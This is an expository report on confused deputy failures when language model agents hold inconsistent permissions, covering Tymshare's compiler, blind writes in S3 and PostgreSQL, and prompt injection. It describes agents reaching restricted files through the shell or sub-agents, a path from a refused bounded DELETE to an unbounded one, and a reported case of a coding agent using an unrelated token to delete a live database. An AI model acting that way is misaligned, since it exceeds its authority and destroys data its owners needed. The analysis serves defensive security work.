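# Confused deputy failures when language model agents hold inconsistent permissions

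## How a program comes to misuse its own authority

A confused deputy is a computer program that uses its own authority for a purpose its owner never approved, because it cannot tell whose authority a request should use. Programmers encountered the problem in the 1970s on computers that many customers shared, and it has since become a common security failure, including on the web. It now affects language model agents, which are language models connected to tools and credentials so that they can act as well as answer. An agent might search a mailbox, look up an order and issue a refund. Each step relies on a right that somebody gave the agent beforehand, and these rights may be inconsistent. For instance, an agent may be allowed to delete a record but not to read it.

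### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The name comes from Norm Hardy, an operating system designer. His 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff later changed the compiler to record statistics on which language features people used, in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own home directory.

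SYSX also contained BILL, the billing file. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler asked to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's rights, found its licence for SYSX and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy considered several checks that could be added to the compiler and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject file names that begin with SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the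 compiler every time a new one appeared.

Hardy argued that the code that wrote debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence, and then became wrong although nobody had changed it. To foresee this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then it was not clear what they should have changed.

Removing a program's excess rights limits the damage but does not cure the fault, which is the use of a legitimate right for the wrong purpose. A licence for STAT alone would have saved BILL, but a customer could still have wiped out the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file. Hardy reminded readers who wanted a simpler fix that STAT needed protection too. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) shows the fault more clearly in a simplified version of the story, where the compiler has write access to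 BILL because its job includes recording the bills. It needs every right it holds, yet it still destroys the file when a customer names it.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It received some rights from the customer who ran it and the rest from its licence. It was supposed to use the licence to write the statistics and the customer's rights to write the debugging output. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", but it could not keep their authority separate, because a request to open a file included the file's name and had no place to state which authority should apply. The operating system therefore allowed the write under the licence, when it should have checked the customer's rights and refused.

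Tymshare fixed the problem by adding a "switch hats" system call, which let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before it opened a file. If the compiler had chosen the customer's authority, its request to open BILL would have failed, as it should have. The fix did not generalise well, because some applications needed more than two authorities and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. The rules for opening a file had already been growing more complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy came to favour a design in which a program receives an unforgeable reference to each file instead of a name.

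The compiler destroyed the billing data using only a file name and permission to write. It did not read any of the data, and no step required permission to read. This bears directly on agents with ill-fitting permissions.

### Permissions, authority and names

Much of the vocabulary for describing such cases goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A *principal* is an entity that a system grants rights to and holds accountable for their use. A Tymshare customer with an account is a principal, and so is an agent with its own login.

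A *permission* is a right to perform one operation on one object, written as a pair such as (write, STAT). Saltzer and Schroeder, for example, contrast permission to read with permission to write. The two are separate grants, so a program that holds (write, STAT) does not necessarily hold (read, STAT).

*Authority* is wider than permission and covers everything a principal can bring about, directly or through other programs. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two users of a Unix system. Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so he has the authority to read it through her. A list of permissions can therefore understate what a principal can do, because that also depends on how other programs behave. Similarly, Hardy's customer had no permission to write to BILL, but anyone who could run the compiler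 had the authority to overwrite it, though nobody at Tymshare had decided to allow this.

*Designation* means specifying which object an operation should apply to. Anyone who knows the billing file's name can designate it by typing that name.

An *access control list* is attached to an object and specifies which principals may use it and how. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the list for one file lets Bob and Carol read it and gives Alice no access. Alice and Carol may write to a second file that neither of them may read. The format allows write access without read access, and an administrator can grant it without seeing a warning.

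In computer security, a *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The term does not refer to a model's skill. A close equivalent is an open channel to a file that one program has opened and passes to another. The second program can write to that file through the channel but cannot use the channel to reach a different file.

The last term is *ambient authority*, which applies automatically to any request a program makes. Miller and colleagues defined it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compared it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. When a Unix program asks to open a file by name, it presents no credentials, and the request either succeeds or fails. The home files licence worked the same way, so knowing the name of BILL was enough to get it overwritten.

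### The formal condition

With these terms the failure has a compact definition. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, wrote Priv(p) for the set of permissions that a principal p holds, where each permission is a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a permission (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the permission.
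2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy holds it.
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

In the Tymshare case, U is the customer, D is the compiler and the permission is (write, BILL). None of the four conditions requires malice, trickery or a programming error, so all four could have held if the customer had merely mistyped a file name.

Taken literally, though, the definition also covers programs that are working as intended. When a customer runs the compiler in the ordinary way, the compiler uses its own permission to do normal bookkeeping in STAT, which the customer has no permission to write to. Similarly, a payment service moves money for a shopper who has no direct rights over the bank's systems.

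Gallo dealt with both cases by replacing the user's permissions in the comparison with a set C₀, which holds whatever the requester is entitled to *cause* by this request, including things the requester could not do directly. A deputy is confused when a request designates a target, the deputy acts on that target because of the request, and the action lies outside C₀. The shopper is entitled to cause the payment, so the payment is proper delegation. The customer never designated STAT, so the compiler's write to it counts as the compiler's own operation. Of the three actions, only the write to BILL is a confused deputy failure.

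The change also covers a case that the four conditions miss. Suppose Bob may both read and write a document, and asks a program only to read it. If the program writes to it, the first condition fails because Bob has permission to write, so the definition excludes the case even though Bob didn't ask for the write. Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, therefore tied the condition to the request, so that it is met when the deputy exercises authority that does not belong to the request's authority context. This version is more useful for agents. If a person who may delete every file in an account asks an agent to summarize one of them, any deletion falls outside the request.

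The formalism does not provide a way to decide which actions a request caused and which the deputy took on its own behalf. Gallo listed this as one of the model's limits, because a program under hostile influence could treat an action caused by a request as its own. The distinction was easy to make for the compiler, since writing statistics and writing debugging output were separate jobs in its code, but it is much harder to make for an agent.

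### A language model agent as a deputy

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning. The harness holds the model's instructions and guardrails, such as a rule against submitting an expense claim without the user's confirmation. Tools are the services the model can use, like email or expense software, and the environment determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for all the runtime software that mediates between a model's output and action in the outside world. The broader sense is the relevant one for permissions because it includes the handling of credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept a request.

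*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the software around the model, called the harness, first shows the model a description of each available tool. The model then produces a structured call, a piece of text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Because the model produces only text, whether a call deletes a file or does nothing depends on the harness and on the credentials behind the tool. One study that the review cites counted 177,436 such tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for a single standard, the Model Context Protocol.

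Surapani and colleagues point out that four different parties can fill four roles in an agent system: the user who asked for the task, the actor that chooses the action, the runtime that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request. Hardy's compiler filled two of these roles, since it both made the request and carried the licence. Suppose an employee asks an agent for a sales summary. The model picks a database query, the harness attaches a service account's credentials, and the database checks that account, so the employee's own rights may never affect the decision.

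The model's input causes a further difficulty. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, wrote an agent's choice of action as

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

At step t, the model f produces an action aₜ from the user's prompt p, the record Trₜ₋₁ of all earlier actions and their results, and the stored memory Mₜ. These results can include web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, so the user's instructions and data from any source enter the same context.

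The same call can then be right or wrong depending on its cause. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a command to delete a particular file is a legitimate clean-up if the user's task called for it and an attack if a stranger's text did. To tell the two apart, the harness would need to know which input led to the call. That information isn't explicitly available anywhere, so the harness would have to infer it from the workings of a neural network. Tymshare's programmers could find the place in the compiler's code that handled the customer's file name and make the compiler use the customer's authority there, but a model has no such place because the same computation produces every call.

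Prompt injection is text in a document, message or tool result that the model treats as an instruction, such as a request in an email to forward the user's last ten messages to an outside address. If the model complies, it sends the messages using the user's credentials, although the email's sender had no right to see them.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes language models as an "inherently confusable deputy". Current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt, since both are just text from which the model predicts the next token. David C argued that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the harm it does. This is a strong claim, but it concerns the model rather than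 the whole agent. David C recommended safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do, much as Tymshare's repair changed what the operating system would allow without making the compiler any better at judging file names. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released guidance on adopting agents jointly with five other agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US, and TechInformed reported that it includes a "confused deputy" scenario.

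An agent can also fail this way without any hostile text. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out an old project folder and names one that belongs to another team. The user isn't allowed to delete anything in it, but the agent's service account is. The harness attaches that account's credentials to the request, and the storage system accepts them and deletes the other team's files.

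## The ways a set of permissions can be inconsistent

The service account that deleted the other team's folder had more authority than the request required. Permissions can also be inconsistent with each other, as when an agent is allowed to delete a file but cannot check that it is the right one.

### A working definition

Someone deleting an expired contract from a shared drive would normally open it to make sure it is the right contract, check the expiry date, and look again afterwards to make sure it is gone. These checks confirm the action's target, precondition and result. An agent needs to make the same three checks, and each may require a separate permission.

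This report uses its own definition of inconsistency. Suppose a task calls for an action a. Let O(a) be the observations that would confirm the action's target, precondition and result, and let V be the observations that the agent, or a helper it can trust, can make. A set of permissions is *inconsistent for the task* if it grants a although O(a) ⊈ V, meaning that neither the agent nor a trusted helper can make at least one of the necessary observations. A set is also inconsistent if it forbids an outcome by one route and allows it by another. In that case the agent may see the object it acts on clearly, but its permissions give conflicting evidence about whether their owner wants the outcome.

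The definition mentions a trusted helper because an agent doesn't have to see everything itself. A colleague with read access could confirm that a file is the expired contract. Software can sometimes do the checking too. According to AWS's *DeleteObjects* documentation, a delete request for one type of bucket in Amazon's S3 storage service can include the object's expected size, modification time and ETag (an identifier for one version of its content), and the deletion succeeds only if these match. An agent that got the ETag from somebody who had read the file could delete the right version without reading it.

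An inconsistent set of permissions removes a chance to catch a confused deputy failure. If a request names the wrong folder, an agent that can delete the folder but not look inside it will miss that the files belong to another team, which an agent with read access might notice. The inconsistency is not itself a confused deputy failure, since the agent may never take the action, or may happen to take it correctly.

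Software that enforces permissions may do nothing to prevent inconsistent sets of them. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access control framework for agents that checks the permissions each call needs against those the user has granted. It checks each action separately, so permission to read does not count as permission to write. This separation is sensible, but it also lets a user grant write access to the events of 15 October without read access. In the paper's calendar example, write access includes deletion, so the agent could delete appointments it cannot see. The framework enforces the permissions it is given and relies on people to choose the right ones.

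### Permission to change without permission to read

A principal makes a *blind write* when it changes or deletes an object that it cannot read. Ordinary systems allow this.

In Unix, a directory is a list of names that lead to files, and deleting a file means removing its name from the list. According to the Linux manual's *unlink(2)* page, this requires write access to the directory that contains the file and search permission on the directories along the path. The page does not mention permission to read the file, so a program may be able to delete a file that it cannot read. In a directory with the "sticky bit" set, however, only the file's owner, the directory's owner or a privileged process can delete the file. The system also refuses to delete any file with an immutable or append-only flag.

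It can also be hard to confirm that a file has been deleted. The system reports success once the file's name is removed, but the contents survive if the file has another name or a program still has it open. An agent told to destroy a confidential file would have to rule out both cases before truthfully reporting that the data is gone.

S3 stores objects in buckets, and a single request can delete up to 1,000 objects by name. For ordinary buckets, AWS lists only delete permissions for this request. If S3 does not find an object, it still reports the object as deleted. An agent that misspells a name therefore receives confirmation of the deletion, even though the object it meant to delete is still there.

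The agent might try to check by requesting the object afterwards, but the reply depends on another permission. According to AWS's *GetObject* documentation, a request for a missing object returns "404 Not Found" if the caller has permission to list the bucket, and "403 Access Denied" otherwise. *Why does S3 return 403 instead of 404*, a page on Amazon's question-and-answer site AWS re:Post, demonstrates this with a missing picture. The request returns a 403 at first, and a 404 after the user adds list permission to the policy. The vaguer 403 prevents callers without list permission from discovering which names exist by trying them one at a time.

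For an agent without list permission, a 403 can mean that the object doesn't exist or that the agent isn't allowed to access it. If the agent wrongly assumes it lacks permission, it may ask an administrator for access to an object that isn't there. If it wrongly assumes the object is missing, it may create a new one under the same name and overwrite the original.

An agent can accidentally end up with permission to delete data but not to read it. In some storage buckets, reading an encrypted object requires permission to use the decryption key as well as permission to access the object, and the two may come from different policies. If an administrator grants the storage permissions but forgets the key, the agent can delete these objects but not read them. Databases also separate permission to read from permission to delete, though some forms of the delete command require both.

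### One route closed and another open

S3 can keep several versions of an object. An ordinary request for the current version needs the permission s3:GetObject. According to AWS, a request that includes a version ID needs s3:GetObjectVersion instead. An administrator who grants only s3:GetObjectVersion therefore blocks the ordinary request but still lets a caller who knows the version ID read the same content.

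Coding agents often have this problem on a larger scale, because they usually have two ways to reach a file. The harness provides built-in tools for operations such as reading and editing, and it can check each call against a list of permitted paths. It also provides a shell, through which the agent can run almost any program on the machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 77 of them, restrictions on the built-in tools did not cover the shell, so the agent could use the shell to reach files that it could not read or change with the built-in tools. Another 52 involved filters that inspected the text of a command, which are unreliable because many different commands can have the same effect.

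The counts show that the gap between built-in tools and the shell is a recurring problem across products. They don't measure how often agents misuse files, because they come from bug reports, forum posts and security write-ups, and people rarely report a task that went well.

### Measuring what a configuration allows

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap directly by working out which of 599 outcomes three coding agents could bring about under 13 configurations. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. The outcomes fall into seven themes, from files and running programs to user accounts, databases and business records. Each has a fixed starting situation and a test for completion. For example, a deletion counts only if the intended files are gone and certain other files remain, and a deployment counts only if the running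 application has changed. The agent can use any tool unless the outcome specifies one.

The central idea is the *minimal sufficient coalition*, a group of principals who can together bring about an outcome and who could not do so if any one of them dropped out. Chen and colleagues illustrated it with a bank that owes a client compensation:

- In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments. No group can pay the client, so there is no coalition.
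- In bank B, the case handler can pay directly. The only minimal coalition is {case handler}.
- In bank C, the case handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it. The only minimal coalition is {case handler, reviewer}.

The principals present can change during a session, for example when an agent starts a sub-agent to take over part of the work. For each outcome x, the method therefore finds the minimal coalitions M_q(x) in every state q that a configuration C permits, and collects them:

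H_C(x) = ⋃ M_q(x), over all permitted states q

If H_C(x) is empty, the configuration cannot bring about outcome x. Otherwise, the size of the smallest coalition in H_C(x), written m_C(x), is the minimum number of principals who must take part. *System Authority* is the share of the 599 outcomes that the configuration can bring about, and *Authority Separation* is the average of m_C(x) over the outcomes it can bring about.

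To find the coalitions, Chen and colleagues read each product's source code to identify the principals and what each could do. They then carried out the operations in test environments, where each successful run showed that some group of principals was sufficient. They also checked whether part of that group, or a smaller group using another route, could succeed. They had to check every permitted route, because a single route that avoids the reviewer makes the reviewer unnecessary.

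| Configuration | Outcomes reached | By one principal | By two | By three | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
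| Gemini Default, with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, with model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo, with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan, with model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

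OpenCode has a Build mode for carrying out work and a Plan mode mainly for planning it. Both modes allow the same 537 outcomes, all without the user's participation, even though the main agent in Plan mode cannot use the built-in editor on ordinary project files. The agent can get around this restriction through the shell, because OpenCode does not confine shell commands to a sandbox that limits which files they can reach. It can also start sub-agents that have the shell, including one with Build's editing rights.

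Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell from the agent's tools, along with a general-purpose sub-agent that has shell access in the other modes. Only built-in routes remain, mostly for reading. The number of outcomes falls from 552 to 76, and none of those left is deletion. The two Plan modes have similar purposes but very different effects, because most of the outcomes depended on the shell and only Gemini CLI removes it.

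OpenCode's Plan mode meets the second part of the definition of inconsistency, since it forbids an edit by one route and allows it by another. This is a mistake if the user relied on Plan mode to keep files unchanged, because the agent can still change them, but not if the user only wanted a plan before any code. When the editor blocks a change, the agent cannot tell from its permissions which the user wanted.

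Approval settings can also conflict. Both of OpenCode's main agents must ask the user before using the built-in tool to read a project's .env file, which often holds passwords and keys. A sub-agent for exploring code can read the same file with the same tool without asking.

In Codex, the choice of mode mostly affects who must take part. Ask and Auto allow 597 outcomes, and Full Access adds only two. But 279 of those 597 outcomes need a reviewer as well as the agent, and the reviewer is the user in Ask and another model in Auto. In Full Access, the agent can achieve all 599 outcomes alone. Chen and colleagues also gave each principal a score, *Principal Authority*, which is an average over all 599 outcomes. For each outcome, the value is 1 if the principal can act alone, 1/2 if its smallest coalition has two members, 1/3 if it has three, and 0 if the principal cannot contribute. The main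 Codex agent scores (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764 in Ask mode and 1.000 in Full Access. Sub-agents with the same rights score the same and do not lower the main agent's score, because adding another agent that can act alone does not make anyone's approval necessary.

The model that reviews requests in Codex's Auto mode is another example of a misleading label. Its permission profile is read-only, yet it could cause 134 outcomes by itself. Most were reads, but 27 changed something, and in one test it cancelled uncommitted changes to a database through a connection that was already open. The profile restricted the reviewer's actions on files but did not prevent these other effects.

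These figures apply to particular software versions from August 2026 and cover what is possible, regardless of likelihood or harm. Every outcome has equal weight, so reading a file's type counts as much as deleting a directory. A careless reviewer also counts the same as a careful one. If the researchers missed a route, the true number of outcomes could be higher and the number of necessary participants lower. The main limitation here is that AuthorityLens can find conflicting routes but not blind writes. It credits an agent with a deletion if the right file disappears, even if the agent had no way of knowing it was the right file.

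### Instructions narrower than the credential

A user may tell an agent not to read a private key while the agent runs under the user's account, which can read the key. The instruction exists only as text in the model's input, and the operating system enforces only the account's rights. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues examined, the model did not follow a user's instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's input while condensing a long session (some reports involved both). Once the instruction is gone, the account's rights are the only remaining evidence of what the user permits, and they allow far more than the instruction did.

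An agent's permissions can be less specific than the user's instructions. In one report, the user asked the agent to delete only the files the agent had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Ordinary file permissions allow or forbid deletion regardless of who created the file or during which task. Similarly, Sharma and Grossman described an agent that needs to add one event to a calendar but receives access to the whole calendar service. If the user then asks it to find room for a meeting, it might delete other events. Finer permissions would prevent this error, but they cannot capture everything a user means by a request, so the permissions and the instructions will usually still differ somewhat.

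### Power over permissions without use of the object

The owner of a Unix file can remove their own permission to read it. They then cannot open the file, but they can restore the permission at any time. Organisations use the same separation deliberately. For example, an administrator who decides which staff can open the payroll files does not need to read them. The Bell-LaPadula model, an influential early model of computer security, treats "control", the power to give or withdraw someone else's access, as a right separate from reading and writing.

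If an agent with this power can also change its own permissions, it may later be able to do something it was first refused. In the S3 example with the missing picture, the user got a clearer error by adding list permission to the user's own policy. An agent that could edit that policy could add the same permission and then list the bucket, even if its first request to list it was refused. Miller and Shapiro pointed out that what a principal may do later depends on the current permissions, the rules for altering them and the behaviour of everyone who can alter them. An analysis that ignores behaviour can reliably show that a principal will never gain some permission, but otherwise it can show only that the principal might. They added that no general method can decide the question for some sets of rules, although researchers have proved that it is decidable for at least three real protection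 systems.

Missing read access is also a problem when the agent changes permissions for other people. Suppose a manager asks it to share the third-quarter folder with a contractor. The agent cannot see that somebody has saved a salary spreadsheet there. Unless the manager or someone else checks the folder, nobody has confirmed that the contractor should see everything in it.

### A grant that ends partway through a task

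A set of permissions can become inconsistent during a task. An agent that moves records to a new system has to copy each one, check the copy and delete the original. If it loses access to the new system after copying, it can still delete the originals but can no longer check that the copies are complete.

Some grants are designed to expire. For one type of S3 bucket, AWS recommends temporary session tokens, which a program must replace when they run out. Amazon's own software replaces them automatically to avoid interruptions. But if an administrator has withdrawn permission to create sessions, the program can't get a new token and loses access when its current one expires, however far along its task is.

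Access can also end because of what the agent itself has done. The Brewer-Nash model, which dates from 1989, prevents conflicts of interest in firms such as consultancies. It puts each object o in a dataset ds(o), which holds one client's information, and puts the datasets of competing clients in the same conflict-of-interest class coi(o). Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, restated its rules precisely. If N records which objects each subject s has accessed, then s may read o only if

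for every o′ with (s, o′) ∈ N: ds(o′) = ds(o) or coi(o′) ≠ coi(o)

and may write to o only if

for every o′ with (s, o′) ∈ N: ds(o′) = ds(o).

A consultant who has read one bank's file therefore cannot read a rival bank's. The consultant may still read an oil company's file, but after that cannot write to the bank's file or the oil company's, because doing so could put one company's secrets in the other's file. An agent under these rules could draft a report in the bank's folder, look up a figure from the oil company and then be unable to save the report. The policy's designers intended it to remove write access in this way, without an administrator intervening.

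Capozucca and colleagues noted that the original model left this loss of write access implicit, and proposed a separate table that records who currently has write access. Such a table could also help an agent that could check it and the rules before opening the second file.

### Asymmetries that somebody intended

Many permission sets are lopsided on purpose. A drop box, for example, is a folder where people can add files but can't see what others have added, which suits sealed bids or exam papers. Submitters already know what is in their own files, so read access would give them little except a chance to see competing bids. They lack only confirmation that their files arrived, which a receipt can provide.

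Append-only logs let a program add entries but not change or remove old ones. According to the Linux manual, append-only files cannot be deleted, so an intruder who takes over the program cannot simply delete the log to hide what happened. A program can record a new event correctly without reading earlier entries.

Brewer and Nash's rules may allow something similar. Their original paper was ambiguous about whether write access includes read access. On one interpretation that Capozucca and colleagues describe, someone who has not yet read any client's data may write to every client's dataset. These writes reveal no client's secrets, since the writer has not learned any.

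The Bell-LaPadula model applies this reasoning to classified information. It ranks people and documents by level, and lets people read at or below their own level and write at or above it, so information can move up but not down. Someone cleared for secret material can therefore add a report to a top secret file and be unable to read it afterwards. *Role Hierarchies and Constraints for Lattice-Based Access Controls* (Sandhu, 1996) distinguishes this liberal version of the rule from a strict version that forbids writing upward. Both keep secrets from leaking downward, but only the strict version prevents people from damaging higher-level files they cannot see. That danger is small if they can only add text, but considerable if they can overwrite what is there.

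Separation of duty divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone, as at Bank C in the AuthorityLens example. The case handler's permissions look incomplete because they allow requesting a payment but not making it, and the reviewer's look just as odd. Together, the two sets of permissions let the bank pay a client only after two people have considered the payment. Under the definition above, the reviewer is the case handler's trusted helper.

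If an agent can write to a folder but not read it, that does not necessarily mean someone made a mistake, because the same permissions can be consistent for one task and inconsistent for another. Suppose the folder is a drop box for expense claims. To submit a new claim, the agent needs only the claim and a receipt. To replace yesterday's claim, it needs to know that the claim is still there, that it has the right file name and that nobody has paid it. If neither the agent nor anyone it can ask can find this out, permission to overwrite the file is not enough to do the task correctly.

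## What happens when an agent can change data it cannot read

An agent that can replace an expense claim but cannot read it depends on people to give it the right file name. They usually do, but when they do not, the agent cannot detect the mistake and may replace the wrong claim.

### How a blind write reaches the wrong record

Suppose a customer called Maria Lopez has two accounts, and a manager asks a support agent to delete the duplicate. The agent's credentials let it delete accounts but not search for or open them, and the deletion tool accepts only an account number.

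An agent with read access would search for the name, open both accounts and work out which was the duplicate. This agent has to get a number from somewhere else, such as the manager's message, an old support ticket, its stored memory or a guess. It calls the tool with 48213. The service confirms that the agent may delete accounts, deletes that one and returns a success code, and the agent reports that the duplicate is gone. If 48213 belonged to another customer, nothing in this sequence would have revealed the mistake, because the service never checked whose account it was and the success code means only that the deletion ran.

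*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) distinguishes this mistake, taking the right action on the wrong target, from choosing the wrong tool. It argues that an agent can do well on ordinary measures of tool use and still act on the wrong record.

The harm from a wrong identifier depends partly on how the system assigns identifiers. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) surveys public documentation and reports that the identifiers agents handle include sequential counters, often for tickets and issues, and random strings. If a counter has reached 50,000 and most of the accounts still exist, an identifier with a mistyped digit will probably match another account. A fully random identifier is so long that a mistyped one almost certainly matches nothing. Randomness does not help, though, if the agent copies a valid identifier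 that belongs to a different record.

A mistake alone can cause this. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to create a validation task for a configuration change to a service called admin-api. The agent put the change request's number, CHG-DIAG-013, in the field for the service's name. Nobody had misled the agent, and it had made 17 calls for information during the task. The test environment rejected the call, but a service that accepts any valid account number would not catch a mix-up between two accounts.

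An attacker can supply the account number through any text that they can write and the agent will read, including tickets, shared documents, web pages and any memory the agent has built from them. Someone who wants account 48213 gone could file a ticket that falsely describes it as Maria Lopez's old account. This agent cannot check the claim, and a filter that looks for injected commands may let the ticket through because it contains no instruction. The manager's message is harder to tamper with, unless the manager copied the number from the same ticket.

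### Whether "confused deputy" is the right term

Strictly, a deletion is a confused deputy failure only if someone who had no right to cause it did so. The false ticket fits, because its author has no right to delete account 48213 and gets the agent to do it. Gallo's four conditions also cover an honest slip, such as when a manager who may delete only northern accounts types a southern account's number by mistake. If the manager may delete any account and the agent guesses the number, nobody with lesser rights chose the target, so in the strict sense the agent has only made a mistake.

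The broad use covers any case where a program's standing authority produces an effect its owner did not approve. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) is closer to this use, because it applies the confused deputy analysis to every tool an agent can see, whether or not anyone has misled the agent. It argues that high-risk authority should be available only when the task calls for it. Gallo's later version of the condition compares an action with the request behind it, so it also covers the guess, since the manager asked for a different account.

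Checking the manager's rights before each deletion would stop the strict cases, but it would not stop the agent from deleting the wrong account on a guess, since the manager is entitled to delete that account too. Preventing that error requires checking that the account is the one the manager meant.

### A database that refuses the careful command

A blind write can do much more damage in a database, where one command can delete many rows. Suppose a PostgreSQL table called sessions has 10,000 rows, of which 200 are stale because nobody has used them since 2024. An administrator wants an agent to remove the stale rows and grants it DELETE, the privilege to remove rows, but not SELECT, the privilege to read them. The agent could try two commands, with these results:

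```
DELETE FROM sessions WHERE last_used < '2025-01-01';
ERROR:  permission denied for table sessions

DELETE FROM sessions;
DELETE 10000
```

The first command has a condition that reads the last_used column, so PostgreSQL rejects it. The second has no condition, so it reads no columns and PostgreSQL runs it. This deletes the 200 stale rows along with 9,800 that the administrator wanted to keep.

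Both results follow from PostgreSQL's official manual. According to its *DELETE* page, a DELETE command needs the DELETE privilege on the table and the SELECT privilege on any table "whose values are read in the condition". Without a condition, the command deletes every row. Crunchy Data's *Privileges* page, which copies another part of the manual, adds that in practice any nontrivial DELETE also needs SELECT.

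The PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane demonstrated this behaviour in a mailing list reply, *Re: Permission Problem for DELETE* (Lane, 2008). He created an empty table and a user with permission to delete and update but not to read. A delete without a condition succeeded, but a delete with a condition failed with "permission denied". Lane then documented this in the manual, noting that the behaviour follows the SQL specification.

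An agent could get from the first command to the second through ordinary troubleshooting. The error message names the table but not the missing privilege, so an agent that knows it has permission to delete from the table might blame the condition and remove it. This step is hypothetical, and a careful agent would stop at the error.

PostgreSQL reports how many rows it deleted, so an agent that expected 200 would see that something had gone wrong. If it had run the command inside a transaction, whose changes take effect only when the user commits them, it could still cancel the deletion. But a matching count does not prove that the agent deleted the right rows. A condition that picks each row at random with probability 0.02 reads no column, so it needs no SELECT privilege. It would delete about 200 rows, of which only about 4 would be stale. The agent also could not list the deleted rows,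 because returning their contents requires SELECT.

An Oracle session in *A Logical Formalization of a Secure XML Database* (Gabillon, 2014) illustrates the reason for this rule. A user who could update a table of employees but not read it raised the salary of everyone earning more than 3,000. The database reported that it had updated two rows, so the user learned that two employees earned that much. Further commands with other thresholds could have revealed more. PostgreSQL prevents this leak by refusing the condition, but that also rules out the bounded deletion. Gabillon proposed that a write should instead select its targets from the data the user is allowed to see. Under that proposal, an agent that cannot see any of the rows could not delete them, even with the unconditional command.

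The administrator can repair the example without showing the agent the table's contents. PostgreSQL can grant SELECT on a single column, so the agent could receive it for last_used alone. The bounded command would then work, but so would the unbounded one. Row-level security, described on PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* page, is safer. The table's owner writes a policy that limits deletion to rows meeting a condition, and the database applies it to every DELETE command the agent sends. If the policy covers only stale rows, the unbounded command deletes those 200 and leaves the rest. The agent needs no read access for this, because PostgreSQL requires it only when the agent's own command reads a column.

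### An agent that could have looked

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The case resembles a blind write, but the agent's permissions allowed it to check its target.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account soon afterwards, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains, and it used the token to ask Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete the volume. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

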